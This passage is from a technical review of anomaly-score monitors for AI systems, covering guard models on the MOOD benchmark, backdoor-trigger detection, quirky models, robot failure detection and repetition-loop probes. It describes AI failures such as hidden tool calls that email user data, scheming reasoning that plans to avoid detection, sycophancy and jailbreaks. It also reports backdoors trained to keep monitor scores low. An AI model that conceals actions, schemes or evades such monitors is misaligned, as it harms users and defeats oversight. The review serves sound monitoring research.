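- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant takes an action and conceals it. Asked whether 17 is prime, it emails the user's profile and conversation log to somebody, then replies only that 17 is prime.
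- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written-out reasoning reveals a malicious goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions.

In the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets, the prompts resemble those in the training data and only the responses differ in kind. To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the guard's training data for each one. The model flagged 0.3% to 7.8% of conversations as matches, depending on the failure, and they attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

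### Adding the distance to a guard score

The main guard is a version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned to score how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. To build the deviation score, Feng and colleagues ran the safe training conversations through this guard, recorded the final-layer activations at the last token, and fitted a single Gaussian to them. The distance of a new conversation from that Gaussian then joins the guard's own score in a weighted sum:

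combined score = guard score + λ × distance.

The weight λ is necessary because distances typically run from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the control limit is 4. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 60 has a total of −5 + 0.1 × 60 = 1. Another conversation has a guard score of −4, which is nearly as reassuring, but a distance of 95. Its total is 5.5, which raises an alarm.

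With a large λ, random variation in the distance would outweigh the guard's output. Feng and colleagues therefore chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They did not use any of the seven new failures to make this choice. They set the control limit so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm.

They also tried perplexity, using a second model trained on the safe conversations. The table shows recall for each combination:

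| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
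| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard had learned to catch. The last row leaves them out. Recall is then about seven points lower throughout, but adding the distance raises it by 6.8 points instead of 6.0.

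Feng and colleagues report the distance only in combination with the guard, so it is unclear how many failures the distance would catch by itself. They compared six ways of extracting the activations for it. Five raised the published average to only 39.3–40.6%, while the sixth, which used the guard's activations at the last token, raised it to 44.8%. Choosing the best of six by their test results would exaggerate the benefit somewhat. But the distance also improved the average for each of five other guards, by 2.6 to 7.6 points, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the benefit.

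Adding the distance raises average recall about as much as lowering the guard's limit to allow twice as many false alarms on familiar conversations. The guard alone has an average recall of 44.1% at a false positive rate of 2%, almost the same as the guard and distance together at 1%. The gain from adding the distance depends heavily on the limit, and is only 1.2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5% but 12.2 points at 2%. The limit is not very precise, because 1% of the 2,160 safe test conversations is only about 22.

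A larger guard is a more expensive alternative. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both extra scores had an average recall of 36.7%, while a guard about twenty times larger had 36.0% without the scores. An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than a single one (37.1%), because their outputs were nearly the same.

### Failures that the distance misses

Adding the distance raised recall by 18 points on jailbreaks and 11 on scheming, which together account for about 60% of the total gain. Both kinds of text tend to look unusual, since jailbreaks may contain ciphers or elaborate role-play, and the scheming responses contain private reasoning that an ordinary reply would leave out. The distance may therefore respond more to the format of the scheming responses than to the scheming itself.

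On insecure code, the guard and distance together caught 1.8% of cases, or about 36 of 1,998. Random alarms on 1% of conversations would have caught about 20. The guard alone caught none, so it evidently rated these conversations as safer than many normal ones. It probably did something similar with tool use, because tool calls in the training data always succeed and the conversations count as safe, which would train a guard to rate tool use as harmless.

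The failure on insecure code is surprising because a request to complete a web application looks different from the everyday questions in the guard's training data. The distance score should therefore be high even if it doesn't reflect the security hole itself. Feng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations of their largest Qwen guard, which has 32 billion parameters. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and many of the new failures lay close to those conversations. The guard had learned only the features that separate safe from unsafe, much as the animal classifier tested by Li and colleagues had a task that didn't require telling dogs from cats.

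Feng and colleagues also report that the distance helped most on the failures farthest from this line, including insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception. But they measure improvement relative to the guard's original recall, so any increase from zero counts as infinitely large. For the same guard, adding the distance raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 32% to 54% on jailbreaks. An operator who wants to catch more failures would conclude that the distance helped most with jailbreaks.

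Perplexity missed different cases because it averages over all tokens. It rises when most of a response is strange, as with extravagant flattery. If only 10 tokens out of 500 are surprising, such as those naming an unsuitable tool, averaging shrinks their contribution by a factor of 50. Perplexity reduced recall on both kinds of tool deception, and adding it to the distance in those cases undid most of the distance's gain.

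More varied training data may help more than either score. Feng and colleagues retrained the Gemma guard seven times, each time adding examples of six of the new failures and testing on the seventh. Average recall on the held-out failure was 52%, compared with 38% for the original guard plus distance. For hidden tool calls, recall was 41%, compared with 8.5%. Part of the gain comes from similarities between the test sets, since examples of one kind of tool deception make the other kind easier to recognise. Insecure code resembled none of the other failures, and its recall was still only 1.9%. Labelled examples of related failures are therefore worth collecting, but neither they nor the distance protect much against a failure unlike the others.

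### The cost to harmless newcomers

The 1% false positive rate applies only to conversations like those in the training data. To test the method on unfamiliar but harmless ones, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. With perplexity it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%, although the latter combination caught fewer than one in fifty examples of insecure code.

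Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check anomalies and add the harmless ones to the reference data. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations lowered the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, and average recall of failures stayed at 44.8%.

The formula for the distance makes it plausible that 20 extreme examples among thousands could make similar cases look much less extreme. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 reference cases lie 100 standard deviations from the mean in a direction where the others hardly vary. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 21, which reduces the contribution of such a case to the squared distance from 10,000 to about 480.

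The repair also makes harmful cases that lie in the same direction look less unusual. A harmful request in Swahili would probably be affected this way, and the guard's training data might not have included any. MOOD contains no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall figure cannot show whether the update made them harder to catch. An operator should test this before relying on the repair, because attackers translate requests into languages that safety training covers poorly.

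Somebody also has to find the 20 examples. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 harmless conversations a day and 2,000 of them are suddenly in Swahili. The combined score would raise about 1,968 false alarms on the Swahili conversations and 980 on the others. A reviewer who reads Swahili could check 20 quickly, after which the daily number of Swahili false alarms would fall to about 150. Swahili speakers would still face more than seven times the usual rate. This work seems manageable for one language, but less so for a service whose users keep bringing new subjects, file formats and ways of writing, since somebody would have to notice each one and confirm that it was harmless.

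The reply from Feng and colleagues is therefore convincing for novelty that arrives in large, recognisable groups, and much less so for one-off oddities.

### An alarm after the last word

MOOD gives each monitor a finished conversation. The guard and the distance score use the last token of the assistant's final response, and perplexity averages over the whole exchange. The experiment therefore measures detection and cannot show whether any score would have risen before the model misbehaved.

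Detection after the assistant finishes its response is still useful for some failures. A service can withhold a sycophantic reply or insecure code until the monitor has scored it. For a hidden tool call, detection may be too late, because the assistant has already sent the email with the user's data by then. To prevent this, a monitor would have to score the conversation before each tool call, which MOOD does not test.

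Computing the score earlier, from the prompt alone, would also remove much of the evidence, because the prompts in the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets come from the same source as the normal ones. MOOD's monitors run each conversation through the guard and don't use the activations of the model that wrote the responses, so they could not detect any internal sign of what that model was about to do.

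### Models that follow a name in the prompt

Mechanistic anomaly detection records how the monitored model computes its answers on trusted cases, then flags cases where the computation looks different, without specifying in advance what might go wrong. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this method on models with a planted quirk. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. They trained the models to answer correctly if a name like Alice appeared in the prompt, but to use a faulty rule of thumb if a name like Bob appeared. The rule gave the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

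The reference data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. The detector thus had to flag the Bob-like cases without flagging new names or harder questions when the model was answering properly. This demanding test is fairly realistic, because the cases that people can check are usually the easy ones.

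Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of measurement, including plain activations. They used attribution features, which estimate how much altering each of the model's attention components would change its answer, and probe features, which estimate how such alterations would affect a simple classifier trained to predict that answer. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector with a small number of active features, to break activations into more interpretable parts.

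They scored most of these with the Mahalanobis distance and with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the reference data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. The table gives average AUROC over the tasks for separating Bob-like from Alice-like prompts:

| Measurement | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
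| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

The Mahalanobis distance came second to the local outlier factor in all six comparisons, though by only 0.02 or 0.03 on plain activations. It did far better than two other methods that Johnston and colleagues tried on Mistral. A classifier trained to recognise common misconceptions had an AUROC of 0.642, and a measure of how much the answer changed when they rephrased the question did no better than chance. They dropped a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance after it did poorly in preliminary tests.

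Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test cases. The best one finds directions in which the test cases vary much more than the reference data do, and gives extra weight to distance along those directions. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could use this method on a batch of past conversations, but not to catch misbehaviour the first time it occurs.

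The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table shows AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance on activations, averaged over the layers of each model:

| Task | Mistral | Llama | Llama learned the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.936 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.867 | 0.504 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.597 | 0.532 | Yes |
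| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.812 | 0.513 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.549 | 0.525 | No |
| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.419 | No |

On the last three tasks, Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no difference in behavior to detect. The published average for Llama still includes these tasks. Without them, the layer-combined Mahalanobis score averages 0.857 instead of 0.741, and the local outlier factor averages 0.843 instead of 0.762, which reverses their order. The Mahalanobis score thus did quite well on average where there was something to detect, but the arithmetic tasks account for this. On city populations and sentiment, where Llama had also learned the quirk, the score was no better than chance or barely better.

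An unrelated change in the data can make the score unreliable, as happened with the science questions. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the reference questions and "false" for more than 99% of the test questions. Nearly every test case was therefore unusual, and the distance ranked the two groups slightly worse than chance, as it did with some of the toxic texts in the previous section.

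Switching to another kind of measurement would not have solved the problem, because tasks that were hard for the Mahalanobis distance were usually hard for the other scores too. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on the same activations. Attribution features were less closely related (0.60) and sometimes worked where activations failed, but simply joining the two sets of features did not improve results.

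### The name or the conduct

The prompts in the two groups also differ in the name, so a detector could separate them without reacting to the faulty reasoning. In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every quirky one "Bob", and recognising "Alice" was enough. Johnston and colleagues introduced the extra names to prevent this. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance then did no better on any task except one, and often did much worse, so part of its earlier success had apparently come from the name.

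The extra names make the shortcut harder to use but do not rule it out. To follow its training, the model has to distinguish the two groups of names. Its activations may then encode that a name resembles Bob, and a detector could respond to that even if the model went on to answer correctly.

Johnston and colleagues computed AUROC separately for questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer anyway and for questions where it gives a wrong one. A detector of wrong answers should do much better on the second kind. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse on those questions, with 0.790 against 0.828 on Mistral and 0.712 against 0.750 on Llama, so it was detecting the group or the method of reasoning rather than the error.

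Whether this counts as success depends on what the alarm is for. Someone checking whether a model has a second, hidden way of working would want an alarm whenever the model switches to it, even if the answer is right. An operator who wants warning of wrong answers would count an alarm on a right answer as false.

It is unclear whether the distance detects the switch in reasoning or only the type of name. On the three tasks that Llama failed to learn, the prompts contained the same two groups of names but the results were near chance, which suggests that the names alone are not enough. But Mistral hardly changed its behaviour on modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), and the distance still separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.875. A cleaner test would include a third group of names, new to the detector, for which the model had learned to answer correctly by a different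 method.

Unlike MOOD, this experiment computes the score from the prompt, so an alarm could come before the answer. However, the alarm would warn of a quirk that the prompt itself triggers. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. They think the approach may be useful where little is at stake but is not yet ready for more serious uses.

### Distances across layers and hidden triggers

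A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) proposes a deviation score for detecting such prompts, among other threats. The score needs only 200 normal examples and is available before the model writes its first token.

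The method applies the Mahalanobis distance in two stages. At the last token of the prompt, it takes the difference δ between the activations of each layer and those of the next. It then scores the change at each layer as

s = √( Σ ((δⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)² ),

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the j-th entry over the 200 examples. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, because 200 examples are too few for a full covariance matrix.

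The first stage reduces each prompt to one score per layer, which gives 28 to 48 scores in the models tested. With so few scores, 200 examples are enough to estimate a covariance matrix with some shrinkage. The second stage therefore computes an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the scores, so it can also detect an unusual combination of changes that are individually unremarkable.

Min and colleagues tested four models with seven kinds of trigger and two hidden behaviours, insulting the user and refusing a harmless request. The triggers included the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Current year: 2024" and requests in archaic English. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded after monitoring. The published figures for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are 4.2% and 1.3%, but each excludes one trigger for which about 77% of attacks succeeded. Including the missing triggers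 raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%.

Min and colleagues excluded these two cases because the model also misbehaved on normal prompts, so normal and triggered prompts had similar activations. Excluding them is reasonable for studying the method, but an operator who did not inspect the model's answers to the 200 examples could unknowingly have such a model, and its misbehaviour would then score as normal.

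The two excluded models suggest that the score usually responds to a change in the model's behaviour and not merely to odd words. The experiments with quirky models had not settled this question. The trigger words in the excluded models were just as strange as those in the others, but both models behaved the same way on triggered and normal prompts, and most triggers went undetected. Two faulty models are limited evidence, and giving the same triggers to a model without a backdoor would test the point directly.

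An attacker who knows about the monitor can train the backdoor to keep the score low. Min and colleagues tried this on Llama with three triggers and a monitor that used every layer. At moderate strength, the training made no difference. At the highest strength, 77% of attacks succeeded with one trigger, compared with 17% and 4% with the other two. When the monitor used only one layer near the end of the network, at least 90% of attacks succeeded with each trigger.

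These results come with many more false alarms than MOOD allows. Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10%, but the average for each model was between 12.5% and 15.7%. They attribute the excess to the small reference set. The procedure for setting the limit may also contribute. It leaves out each reference example in turn when estimating the second stage, but still includes that example when calculating the means and standard deviations in the first. Reference cases therefore look slightly more normal than new ones, as in Phase I of process monitoring.

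The reference data must also match the intended use. In tests on emails and programming questions containing hidden malicious instructions, the method detected every instruction written in ordinary language when the reference examples came from the same setting. General instruction-following examples did not work as a substitute. For malicious code hidden in a programming question, where code is normal, recall on Llama was only 43%.

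### Requests that are harmful but plainly worded

Min and colleagues applied the same score to jailbreaks, this time with models that had no backdoor. It flagged 92% to 100% of prompts telling the model to act as an unrestricted AI. As a control, they also gave each model 100 harmful requests without any disguise:

| Model | Normal prompts flagged | Plain harmful requests flagged | AUROC of the distance | AUROC of LLMScan |
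|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0% | 27% | 0.647 | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 65% | 0.805 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0% | 61% | 0.842 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% | 92% | 0.937 | 0.981 |

The score did worse on plain requests because they lack the features that make jailbreaks stand out. A jailbreak may contain a gibberish suffix or an order to ignore all rules, which strongly disturbs the early layers. A short, grammatical question about how to do something harmful differs from a normal prompt mainly in meaning, and ordinary variation in the rest of the score can dilute that difference.

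LLMScan is a classifier trained on labelled harmful prompts. Its much higher AUROC shows that the models do process harmful requests differently, in ways that a classifier can learn from labels. Min and colleagues conclude that the limitation lies in the distance and not in the models' activations, but some of LLMScan's advantage could come from the extra measurements it uses. It skips each layer and replaces individual tokens to see how the model's output or attention changes, which takes between 65 and 113 runs of the model per prompt. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the layer scores.

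Some of the variation between models comes from the control limit. Qwen2.5-14B, the model with the highest recall, also flagged the most normal prompts. But its AUROC was the highest too, so the distance did separate the two groups better in that model. Min and colleagues suggest that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly, but this is a guess, since the experiment covered only four models from three families, and only one pair differs mainly in size. The harmful and normal prompts also come from different collections, so differences in style may have helped separate them.

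A flagged request is also not a failure if the model refuses it. Min and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary failure, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They took the reference data from the same set of questions, so the test questions did not stand out by topic or style, and checked whether the score was higher for questions that the model then got wrong. AUROC was 0.567 for Llama, 0.580 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.475 for Gemma. They had expected this result because nothing about such a question is unusual when the model reads it.

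## Experiments that time the alarm against the failure

Most of the experiments so far score a prompt or a finished response, so they cannot show whether a score rises before a failure that develops step by step. Four studies record when the alarm came, but only one of them times a true deviation score. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) monitors robots with a Mahalanobis distance. It measures how long before the end of the task the alarm came, but the task may end well after the robot's decisive mistake. The other three studies time alarms against the failure itself, but their detectors were trained on examples of failure.

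### A distance score for robots

Robots are a promising place to look for early warnings because each action affects what the robot's cameras record next. If a gripper grasps a cup slightly off-centre, the cup tilts, the next image looks a little less like the training data, and the next movement may be worse. A deviation score could rise before the cup falls.

Seligmann and colleagues monitored vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction into movements. A VLA plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few, then takes new images and plans again. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 with 3.6 billion parameters and X-VLA with 0.9 billion. Each model attempted six tasks on a real robot, about 80 times per task, and many simulated tasks.

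The monitor combines two scores, and the first is a Mahalanobis distance. The VLA produces one activation vector for each action in the plan just before its last layer. The researchers ran the fine-tuning data through the model once and estimated a separate mean and covariance matrix of these vectors for each position in the plan. Whenever the robot makes a new plan, the monitor computes the squared distance at every position and keeps the largest.

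These models produce a plan by refining random numbers in several steps, so the activations, and therefore the score, can vary even when the images do not. To make the score steadier, Seligmann and colleagues drew one set of random numbers, reused it for every input, and recorded the activations at the first refinement step. The result can still depend on which numbers they drew. On a kitchen task with π0.5, the 95% interval for average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) ran from 0.41 to 0.82 across three draws.

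Using separate statistics for each position also helped. On the same task with X-VLA, sharing one mean and covariance across all positions lowered average precision from 1.00 to 0.67. The researchers suggest that predicting a movement far ahead is harder than predicting the next one and produces different activations.

The second score measures how much successive plans disagree. Each new plan overlaps with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. The monitor averages the differences between the two plans over this overlap, then divides by how far the new plan moves the gripper. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm, and the new one puts it at 10, 13 and 16 cm. The average difference is 1 cm and the new plan moves the gripper 6 cm, so the score is 0.17. If the new plan moved it only 1 cm, as it might during a delicate placement, the same average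 difference would give a score of 1.

Robots sometimes change plans for good reasons, so the monitor smooths this second score. Each smoothed value is one tenth of the new score plus nine tenths of the previous smoothed value. If the unsmoothed score jumps from 0.1 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes six new plans to pass 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance needs no smoothing, so it avoids this delay.

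Both scores take little time to compute. They increased the time per plan from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5.

### Control limits from 20 successful runs

Seligmann and colleagues set the control limits using 20 successful runs of each task and no failed ones. They aimed for alarms on at most 5% of successful runs. With only 20 runs, the standard method (conformal prediction) sets the limit at the highest score in any of them. If a new successful run resembles those 20, it has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all of them, which is just under 5%.

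The table shows how many failed runs each score detected on the real robot, and how many successful runs raised a false alarm when either score could trigger one. The published figures for the Cups task are identical for both models, probably by mistake, so the table includes only X-VLA for that task.

| Task and model | Distance: failures caught | Plan agreement: failures caught | Either: failures caught | Either: false alarms |
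|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 7% | 47% | 52% | 0% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 3% | 82% | 82% | 14% |
| Cups, X-VLA | 44% | 94% | 96% | 8% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% | 40% | 96% | 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 61% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 1% | 89% | 89% | 12% |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 89% | 90% | 92% | 17% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 24% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| Stack T, X-VLA | 87% | 89% | 89% | 0% |
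| Stack T, π0.5 | 53% | 35% | 66% | 0% |
| Average | 51% | 67% | 79% | 10% |

On average the distance caught half of the failures, with false alarms on about 5% of successful runs. That is a good result for a score set up without any examples of failure, but the share of failures caught ranged from 1% to 100%. Part of this variation comes from the small calibration set, because a single unusual successful run among the 20 can push the limit far too high. On Blocks with π0.5, the distance had an average precision of 0.73 over all possible limits, but it missed 97% of failures at the chosen limit. More successful runs would make the limit more reliable, and they are much easier to collect than failures.

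The false alarm rates are also imprecise. The researchers set aside 20 successes for calibration, which left only about one successful run of Stack T for X-VLA, so its 0% false alarm rate on that task means very little. The 17% for Mixer is probably one run in six.

The distance tends to do better than disagreement between successive plans when a robot repeats the same motion endlessly or falls back on a default movement unrelated to what is in front of it. Successive plans may agree perfectly in both cases. Disagreement is the better sign when the robot becomes jerky, as it often did on the Blocks task. Both scores can miss a robot that smoothly stops halfway or does not follow its instructions, because its activations and plans may both look normal.

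Seligmann and colleagues tested two other OOD detectors, which train a neural network to recognise familiar activations. Neither beat the Mahalanobis distance on the same activations, on average, when accuracy and timing were considered together, and preparing them took more than twice as long.

### Early in the episode or before the failure

Seligmann and colleagues measure time as a share of an episode, which is one attempt at the task. An alarm halfway through a failed episode counts as 0.5, and a missed failure counts as 1. They average these times over the failed episodes, then add up the averages across all levels of precision higher than that of raising an alarm on every run. Lower totals are better.

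The totals are hard to interpret because they also depend on how often the robot fails. On Blocks with X-VLA, one rival detector gave no useful signal and scored 0.46, the same as an alarm that never goes off. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.26, or 57% of that. Its first alarm therefore came 57% of the way through a failed episode, averaged over the possible limits and counting missed failures as 100%. The figure for plan agreement was 52%.

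The researchers report that the distance typically fires earlier than other detectors of similar accuracy. On Stack T with π0.5, their two scores, the distance and plan agreement, both had an average precision of 0.95, but the distance had the better timing total (0.10 against 0.12). When accuracy differs, the distance can do better or worse on timing. In simulation, its average total was better on X-VLA (0.20 against 0.27) but worse on π0.5 (0.52 against 0.46).

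None of these figures is a lead time. Suppose a robot drops a block 30% of the way through an episode and keeps grasping at the air until time runs out. An alarm at 57% comes after the failure, though it still usefully saves nearly half of the episode. Seligmann and colleagues chose not to mark the moment of failure. They argue that marking it takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a robot can retry, since a dropped block is a failure only if the robot never recovers it.

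The argument is somewhat convincing, but without any such moment the study cannot show whether the distance signals failure in advance. Two of the situations in which it does well, endless repetition and default movements, sound like failures that have already begun.

Differences in run length may also improve the detector's results. Runs of the Drawer task vary widely in length, while the control limit stays constant throughout each run. A longer run gives any score more chances to cross the limit, and a failing robot often takes longer.

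### A detector trained on failed robot runs

*SAFE* (2025) takes the other approach and uses failed runs for training. Its detector is a small neural network that reads the VLA's last-layer activations at each step and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In one version, the failure score is the running total of these numbers. The training labels record only whether a run failed, not when. The aim is a single detector that works on tasks not included in its training runs.

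The study rejects pure OOD detection for this purpose because a general-purpose robot will regularly meet new tasks, and an alarm that treated each one as a failure would be useless. The guard model in the previous section had the same problem with Swahili speakers.

The Mahalanobis baseline in the comparison takes the distance from the activations of successful runs and subtracts the distance from those of failed runs, so it too needs examples of failure and is not a pure deviation score. The nearest-neighbour score uses the same subtraction. The table gives AUROC on tasks that the detectors had not seen.

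| Robot model and setting | Mahalanobis difference | Nearest-neighbour difference | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| π0, simulation | 0.743 | 0.703 | 0.733 |
| π0 (reproduction), simulation | 0.528 | 0.713 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.539 | 0.595 | 0.642 |

On new tasks in simulation, the Mahalanobis difference averaged 0.675 and the trained detector 0.780. The whole gap comes from two of the four settings. In one of them, the reproduction of π0, the Mahalanobis score had a standard deviation of 0.32 across different choices of unseen task, so it must have worked well for some tasks and ranked failures below successes for others. On familiar tasks in simulation, the two methods scored almost the same (0.803 and 0.814). Training on labels therefore helped mainly on new tasks, although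 on the real robot it also helped on familiar ones (0.868 against 0.755).

*SAFE* also controls for run length. One of its simulators ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. A score that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly, much like the length rule for repetitive responses in the first section. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts every run of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing AUROC.

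### Alarms before a person would step in

For *SAFE*, a person watched recordings of failed runs and marked the failure at the moment when they would have taken over from the robot. This moment was obvious for some failures, such as a broken object. If the robot froze, they waited a few seconds before marking a failure, and if it kept missing its grasp, they allowed several attempts. If a run looked fine but ran out of time, they marked its end.

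The trained detector often gave a real warning when judged against these times. In simulation, it predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step, with a limit meant to allow false alarms on 15% of successful runs. The robot has done almost nothing by then, so the activations can reflect little except the scene and the instruction. The detector may therefore have recognised the kinds of task that π0-FAST tends to fail, rather than noticed a movement starting to go wrong. That would still be useful, because an operator could decline to start the task.

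Individual examples suggest that other alarms detected failures rather than predicting them. In one run, the activations moved into a region typical of failures when the robot dropped a pot. On the real robot, one alarm came after the robot froze and another after an object slipped from the gripper.

The way the annotators marked failures also makes the alarms look early. If a robot freezes and the annotator waits three seconds before marking the failure, an alarm that sounds one second after the freeze counts as a warning. There is no comparison with random alarms, which would show how many early alarms to expect by chance when many failures are marked late. The limit does not transfer reliably to new tasks, since successful runs of unseen tasks raised more false alarms than intended in three of the five settings.

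The run-by-run comparison with human judgement covers only the trained detector, so it does not show whether an alarm based on the Mahalanobis difference would have come before or after the annotator's mark.

### Warning of repetition loops

In language models, the start of at least one failure, endless repetition, can be located more precisely. De Negri and colleagues mark it at the first token of the first loop. AUROC was a poor guide to which of their probes warned early, as discussed in the first section. Their evaluation procedure, PREWARN, also measures how often the probes warned in time.

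The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). Another language model labelled which of the responses that reached the 4,096-token limit were loops, and quoted where each loop began. People then checked every response in the test data that had reached the limit. They confirmed at least 97% of the loop labels, but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of those, depending on the model.

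The monitors are linear probes trained to fire from 256 tokens before the onset. Each probe's limit is set so that it raises an alarm on 5% of the healthy responses in a separate validation set. The false positive rate stayed close to this target on new responses to similar prompts, at between 4.5% and 5.6%.

The random alarms used for comparison flag each token with the same small probability, chosen to give the same 5% rate. The table shows the share of looping responses with an alarm in which the first alarm came before the loop. It lists the best of the untrained rules that raised an alarm on at least 90% of looping responses, and the simplest probe, which reads the model's activations without changing them.

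| Model | Looping responses tested | Random alarms | Best untrained rule | Probe | Median first alarm of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 25% | 30% | 66% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama | 284 | 34% | 36% | 59% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral | 315 | 17% | 20% | 26% | 108 tokens after onset |

The probes clearly give warnings on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral, they detect nearly every loop, but usually after it has begun. De Negri and colleagues suggest that Mistral's activations may contain little or no sign of a loop before it starts.

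They also tried adding small trainable adjustments to the layers below the probe. Across both kinds of probe, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before onset on Apertus and Llama, and 44 to 108 tokens after it on Mistral. The adjusted probes flagged more than twice as much of the 256 tokens before onset as the simple probes did, but most of the extra flags fell in responses the simple probes had already flagged, so few additional responses received a warning. The adjusted probes also require a second pass through part of the model.

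The table, in which the untrained rules look almost useless, slightly understates their value because it counts only responses that raised an alarm, and random alarms go off on only about a third of looping responses. Random alarms give timely warnings for 8% of all looping responses on Apertus, compared with 27% for a rule that measures repeated text and 66% for the probe. The repeated-text rule is therefore somewhat informative. According to De Negri and colleagues, it mostly picks out responses that are repetitive from the start and flags much of their text, so its alarms are of little use for predicting when a loop will begin.

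Response length may also explain part of the probes' success. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended. A monitor that became more likely to fire as a response grew longer would therefore fire before some loops without detecting anything specific to them. On healthy responses, every probe flagged more tokens the longer the response ran.

The warnings were also less reliable on prompts from two sources that the training data did not include. The simple probes still caught almost all loops on Llama and Mistral, but the share of first alarms that came before onset fell to 20% and 12%. The false positive rate was below 1%, against a target of 5%, so the limits were stricter than necessary on these prompts. A lower limit might recover some of the lost warnings, but an operator would need healthy responses from the new source to set it.

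This test is harder than the one in *SAFE* because it marks the onset of a loop before the first repeated token. The first pass through a loop looks like ordinary text, so a rule that reads the text can hardly recognise the loop until the second pass, after the marked onset. If the onset were the first repeated token, every alarm would come earlier relative to it.

### The distance score missing from the comparison

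De Negri and colleagues compared the probes with six untrained baselines. One fires when a response reaches the length limit, three measure repeated text, and two measure the model's confidence. None of them uses the model's activations or a Mahalanobis distance. The finding that these baselines hardly beat random alarms is therefore not direct evidence about deviation scores computed from activations.

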